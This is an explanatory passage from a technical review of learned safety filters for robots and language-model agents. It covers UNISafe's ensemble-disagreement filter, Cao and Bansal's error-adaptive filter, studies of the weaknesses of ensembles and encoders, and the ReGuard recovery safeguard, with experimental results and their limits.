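The M&Ms changed the dynamics, but a world model can also be wrong about the original dynamics where it lacks data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a car that must avoid two regions but enters only one of them in the recordings. As soon as an imagined run enters the other region, the model predicts that the car jumps to a safe place.

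Suppose the car's true distances from the second region over five steps would be 3, 2, 1, 0 and −1, where a negative number means a collision. If the model instead predicts 3, 2, 1, 4 and 4, the lowest predicted distance is 1, so the path looks safe. The maximum in the recursion makes this worse because it favors actions whose values are overestimated, as in offline reinforcement learning.

A limit on the density of the predicted latent states does not reliably catch the error, because the state after the jump is familiar. Seo and colleagues compared several ways to detect unfamiliarity when the recordings contained no failures. With the density limit, the filter recognized only 56% of the unsafe states. Including the action in the density raised this to 87%, and their own method reached 95%.

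### Counting disagreement as failure

That method, called UNISafe, trains several extra networks, together called an ensemble, to predict the next latent state from the current one and the action. The robot experiments used five. The networks learn similar predictions where data are plentiful. Elsewhere, their predictions depend more on their random starting weights and tend to differ, so their disagreement u is an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

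Each network predicts both a mean and a spread, because some outcomes are random however much data there is. For two networks that predict the same standard deviation σ and means a distance Δ apart, in one variable, the measure of disagreement simplifies to

u = −ln[(1 + e^(−Δ²/4σ²))/2].

If the means are 1 apart, u is 0.69 when σ is 0.1 but only 0.12 when σ is 1. If the two predictions are identical, u is zero however large σ is. So a path that is hard to predict, such as a bouncing object's, does not by itself count as unfamiliar.

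UNISafe then replaces the margin l(z) in the recursion with

min{l(z), κ(ε − u)},

where ε is a threshold and κ a positive scaling factor. The margin is negative if the classifier detects a failure or if u exceeds ε, so the backup policy learns to avoid unfamiliar transitions as well as known accidents. In the car example, the jump itself should cause disagreement. V depends on the lowest margin along the path, so it stays low even though the states after the jump look safe.

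If even the backup policy's action has a disagreement above ε, a further rule stops the robot so that a person can intervene. In the tests, changing a block's color did not trigger this rule, but larger changes to the scene did.

### What the threshold guarantees

Seo and colleagues choose ε by conformal prediction, the method also used for the robot failure detectors. For one task, they took 100 runs kept out of training and found, for each run, the level that disagreement stayed below in 95% of the steps. They set ε to the 96th smallest of these 100 levels. In a new run of the same kind, there is then at least a 95% chance that disagreement stays below ε in at least 95% of the steps.

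As with the failure detectors, the guarantee limits false alarms but not missed dangers, since the calibration data contain no unfamiliar transitions. It also does not show that the model's predictions are correct in familiar situations, or that V is accurate. Seo and colleagues therefore describe it as an assurance about one component, not the whole robot. They also assume that the robot starts in a safe, familiar state and that nothing unknown disturbs it or its cameras.

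The filter's accuracy depends heavily on ε. In the car test without recorded failures, raising ε by 0.3 cut the share of unsafe states the filter classified correctly from 95% to 43%, while lowering ε by 0.3 cut the share for safe states from 93% to 85%.

### Plucking a block and playing Jenga

In simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three so that the top block landed on the bottom one. The table gives results from 1,000 random starting positions. The last column shows the share of actions that the filter replaced.

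| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Earlier filter, known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Trained only on successful runs | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with randomness counted as unfamiliar | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe failed a third less often than the earlier filter but left 8% of the tasks unfinished. The last version failed slightly less often than UNISafe but left more than a quarter of the tasks unfinished. When the researchers changed the blocks' size, weight and friction, the arm failed in 52% of runs without a filter, 49% with the earlier filter and 22% with UNISafe. UNISafe left 14% of these runs unfinished.

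The hardware test used a Jenga tower and a world model trained on 720 recorded runs. Seo and colleagues replayed the actions from 50 runs in which the tower had collapsed and let each filter intervene. The tower collapsed in 8% of the replays with UNISafe and in 82% with the earlier filter. Replayed actions don't adapt after an intervention, so this test measures whether a filter prevents a collapse but not whether the robot can still finish its turn.

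UNISafe's advantage shrinks as the data improve. In another car test, the recordings consisted of 1,000 careful runs and a varying number of random ones. With 50 random runs, the earlier filter classified 30% of unsafe states as safe, compared with 5% for UNISafe. With 500 random runs, the two filters were equally accurate.

### Predictions that agree and are wrong

In *When World Models Lie*, published in September 2026, John Cao and Somil Bansal of Stanford University argue that disagreement among the networks is an unreliable signal, because they can agree on a wrong prediction or disagree when the robot is in no danger.

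Their first example is a simulated car whose world model was trained on 1,500 runs on normal ground. They added a slippery zone in which the car moves 1.5 times as fast. The car's position, heading and steering were all familiar there, so the networks' predictions of the next state were similar, but all of them were wrong. Disagreement was no higher inside the zone than outside and stayed below the threshold until the car hit an obstacle. This is an external shift, like the car braking on ice in the first section. Adding more networks would not help, since they would all be trained on the same data.

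In the second example, a simulated arm carries a globe past a vase to a shelf. Cao and Bansal made the world model less accurate by changing its time step or giving it old camera images. UNISafe had the fewest failures of all the filters, but it left many runs unfinished. It repeatedly classified the situation as unfamiliar and handed control to the backup policy, until the arm stalled. Cao and Bansal suspect that disagreement is more common in tasks with complex images and many kinds of contact.

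They also tested ACoFi, a filter by Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai that adjusts its safety threshold while the robot operates. ACoFi compares the value estimate for the current state and action with one calculated from the next state, and becomes more cautious if the first was too optimistic. In the slippery zone, both estimates came from the same wrong model and agreed. The threshold did not change in time, and the car crashed.

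### Widening the margin after a wrong prediction

Cao and Bansal instead measure the world model's error directly. At each step:

1. The encoder infers the current latent state from the new images. Its distance from the state that the model had predicted is the prediction error.
2. The filter sets a radius q from the errors so far.
3. It predicts where the task policy's action would lead and searches the latent states within q of that prediction for the lowest V.
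4. The switching rule uses this lowest value instead of V at the predicted state.

When the model is accurate, the radius is small, so the filter rarely intervenes unnecessarily. After large errors, the filter allows for worse outcomes and switches to the backup policy earlier. The error rose sharply as soon as the car entered the slippery zone, and the backup policy steered the car away from the obstacle.

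The radius comes from adaptive conformal inference, a form of conformal prediction for data whose distribution changes over time. The designer chooses α, the share of steps on which the error may exceed the radius, here 20%. The radius is the 1 − αₜ quantile of the past errors, where αₜ starts at 0.2. When an error exceeds the radius, αₜ falls by 0.04 and the radius tends to grow; otherwise, αₜ rises by 0.01. The two changes balance when one error in five exceeds the radius.

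After five such errors in a row, αₜ reaches zero and the radius goes to its upper limit. This limit comes from calibration runs and prevents the search from including latent states that correspond to no physical state.

For a run of T steps, Cao and Bansal prove that, with probability at least 1 − α_cal, the share of errors above the radius is at most

α + α_traj + (max{α, 1 − α} + λ)/(λT).

Here λ is the adjustment speed, 0.05 in the experiments, and α_cal and α_traj are the error rates allowed when setting the upper limit. In the simulated arm task, α_cal was 0.05 and α_traj was 0.1. For 100 steps the bound is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.17 = 0.47, so it allows the error to exceed the radius on almost half the steps. For 1,000 steps the bound is about 0.32.

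The bound covers prediction errors, not accidents, and it requires the new run to resemble the calibration runs. The upper limit depends on this assumption, although the adaptive part of the proof does not. For example, if no calibration run crossed a slippery zone, the bound does not apply to a new run that crosses one. The filter's own interventions can also violate the assumption.

### Throwing a tomato 480 times

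In the hardware experiment, a robot arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. Cao and Bansal replayed 20 successful and 20 failed recordings under each of three conditions with each of four filters, for a total of 480 runs.

Under normal conditions, all the filters prevented many of the failures. When the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan, the original latent filter and ACoFi prevented few, but UNISafe and the new filter still prevented many. UNISafe did well here because the jerk was an unfamiliar action. In the third condition, the world model received images that were ten frames (two thirds of a second) old, and the new filter prevented twice as many failures as the next best filter.

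As in the Jenga test, the recorded actions could not adapt to the filter, so UNISafe could not stall. In the simulated vase task, the policy did respond to the filter. When the world model was less accurate, the new filter had the highest success rate in this task, but UNISafe had fewer failures. The new filter also left more runs unfinished than with an accurate model. Cao and Bansal point out that an unfinished run leaves everything intact, whereas a failure is irreversible, but this argument also favors UNISafe because it had fewer failures.

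This method only reacts to errors that have already occurred. If one pull brings down a Jenga tower, the prediction error appears only as the tower falls, whereas an ensemble may flag the pull beforehand. For a change like the slippery zone, where the first error does no damage, the observed error is the better signal. A filter could use both. The search for the lowest V also raises the computation time per step from about 18 to 40 milliseconds, which is within the 67 that the arm's controller allowed.

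### Uncertainty that falls while errors grow

In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found another weakness of ensembles. They studied the recurrent state space model, the kind of world model used in UNISafe and in Cao and Bansal's filter, on four simulated tasks, including running and hopping. They had the model predict 50 steps ahead from familiar and unfamiliar starting states, then ran the same actions in the simulator and compared the predicted body positions with the simulated ones.

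In imagined runs from unfamiliar states, the ensemble's disagreement started high but soon fell to the level seen from familiar states, while the error in the predicted positions kept growing. The predicted rewards were also higher than those the actions earned. By contrast, when a model predicted joint positions directly, without a latent state, its predictions became unstable and its uncertainty stayed high.

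Berger and colleagues suggest that the latent model pulls imagined runs towards states common in training, which in these tasks also had high rewards. Their evidence comes from two-dimensional plots of the latent states, and they describe the effect as an observation rather than a definitive finding. If they are right, a better measure of disagreement would not solve the problem, because the networks would still be evaluating familiar states that the robot never reached.

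This only partly undermines UNISafe, because disagreement was still informative about single steps, and one step above the threshold is enough to make V negative. But an imagined run could drift back to familiar states without any step crossing the threshold, and V can then be too high, just as the predicted rewards were.

### Hazards missing from the latent state

A filter can also fail because the encoder discards information about the hazard. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, trained a world model on images of a ball in a maze with a randomly placed block. They made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one scene and caused a collision in the other. The block was visible in the images, but the latent states were almost identical. A filter that used these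 states gave the same result for both scenes in every pair.

Mootz and colleagues compared three encoders. They used conformal prediction on labeled unsafe actions to set each threshold so that the filter would accept at most 2% of such actions. Unlike UNISafe's guarantee, this one limits the share of unsafe actions that the filter misses, but it requires labeled examples of them.

| Encoder | Safe actions refused | Block collisions accepted | Goals reached |
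|---|---|---|---|
| World model's own | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| World model's, trained with safety labels added | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Separate, trained only on safety labels | 16% | 3% | 72% |

The first filter accepted 1.8% of all unsafe actions, which was within the limit, but it accepted 15% of those that were unsafe because of the block. The overall rate stayed low because most unsafe actions involved the walls. The filter also rejected many safe actions because it could not distinguish them from unsafe ones with the same latent state.

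With the separate encoder, the ball reached as many goals as without any filter, but 6% of runs ended with the ball touching a wall, compared with 1% or fewer for the other two filters. The results come from one maze and one world model, and the conformal limit applies to random pushes like those in the recordings, not to the pushes a planner would choose.

### Recovery instead of refusal for language-model agents

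*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) applies the same recursion to agents built on language models. Most safeguards for such agents classify a proposed output and block it if it seems harmful. But blocking an output can itself be dangerous. For example, a car that an agent is steering towards an obstacle will keep going if a safeguard blocks the agent's next command.

Their safeguard, ReGuard, replaces a dangerous action with one meant to lead back to safety. The elements of a safety filter have these counterparts in two of the tests:

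| Element | Driving | Online shopping |
|---|---|---|
| State | Position and heading of the car, described in text | Contents of the cart, as text from the web page |
| Action | Answer to a multiple-choice question about steering | Change to the cart |
| Failure set | Collisions and leaving the road | Cart total above $50 at checkout |
| Margin | Distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge | Budget minus cart total |

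Pandya and colleagues use a small language model, Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters, as both the value function and the backup policy. The model's internal encoding of the text is the latent state. They train it by reinforcement learning in a simulator that returns the real outcomes, whereas the robot filters learn from imagined runs. Once trained, the safeguard can protect other agents without access to their weights.

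ReGuard reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs when it drove the car by itself, compared with 85.2% for a comparable controller that received the car's exact position and heading. The best general-purpose model tested, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, succeeded in 39.5% of runs, though much stronger models have appeared since.

Pandya and colleagues also used ReGuard to protect three other language-model agents and compared it with LlamaGuard, an existing safeguard that they had retrained for driving. ReGuard had the highest success rate with every agent. LlamaGuard ended a run whenever it detected danger, which avoided collisions in the simulator but would not stop a real car. Adding a good recovery policy to LlamaGuard barely helped. LlamaGuard had learned to predict only whether the next action would cause a collision, so, like the one-step rule for the car and the wall, it often detected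 danger too late to recover.

The shopping test had only eight starting carts, and the agent could remove at most five items. ReGuard and GPT-4o each stayed within budget in seven cases, while the small model before training did so in five.

In a third test, ReGuard gave spoken-style advice to another language model playing a driver. It intervened at 62% of steps and reduced the failure rate from 54.7% to 25.4%. With a driver that listened only to urgent advice, the failure rate fell from 67.8% to 57.1%. ReGuard's prompt included the correct steering action, so this test measured its ability to persuade the driver rather than its ability to choose the correct action.

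ReGuard does not guarantee that the states with V ≥ 0 form a control-invariant set. They would in a deterministic system if V were exact and the latent state determined the true state, but V is a learned approximation without a proven error bound, and the same text can describe different situations. The recursion also averages over possible next states, so an action with a 90% chance of leaving a margin of 100 and a 10% chance of failing with a margin of −50 still averages 85.

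Because of errors in V, ReGuard classified as safe 44% of the driving actions from which its own backup policy could not recover. Pandya and colleagues conclude that ReGuard overestimates its ability to recover.

The method also needs a simulator that can reliably detect whether harm has occurred, and a failure set fixed in advance. A cart total is easy to compute, but when an agent writes emails or changes a company's software, the harm may depend on how people react weeks later. Pandya and colleagues describe the lack of suitable simulators as an open problem in many such areas.
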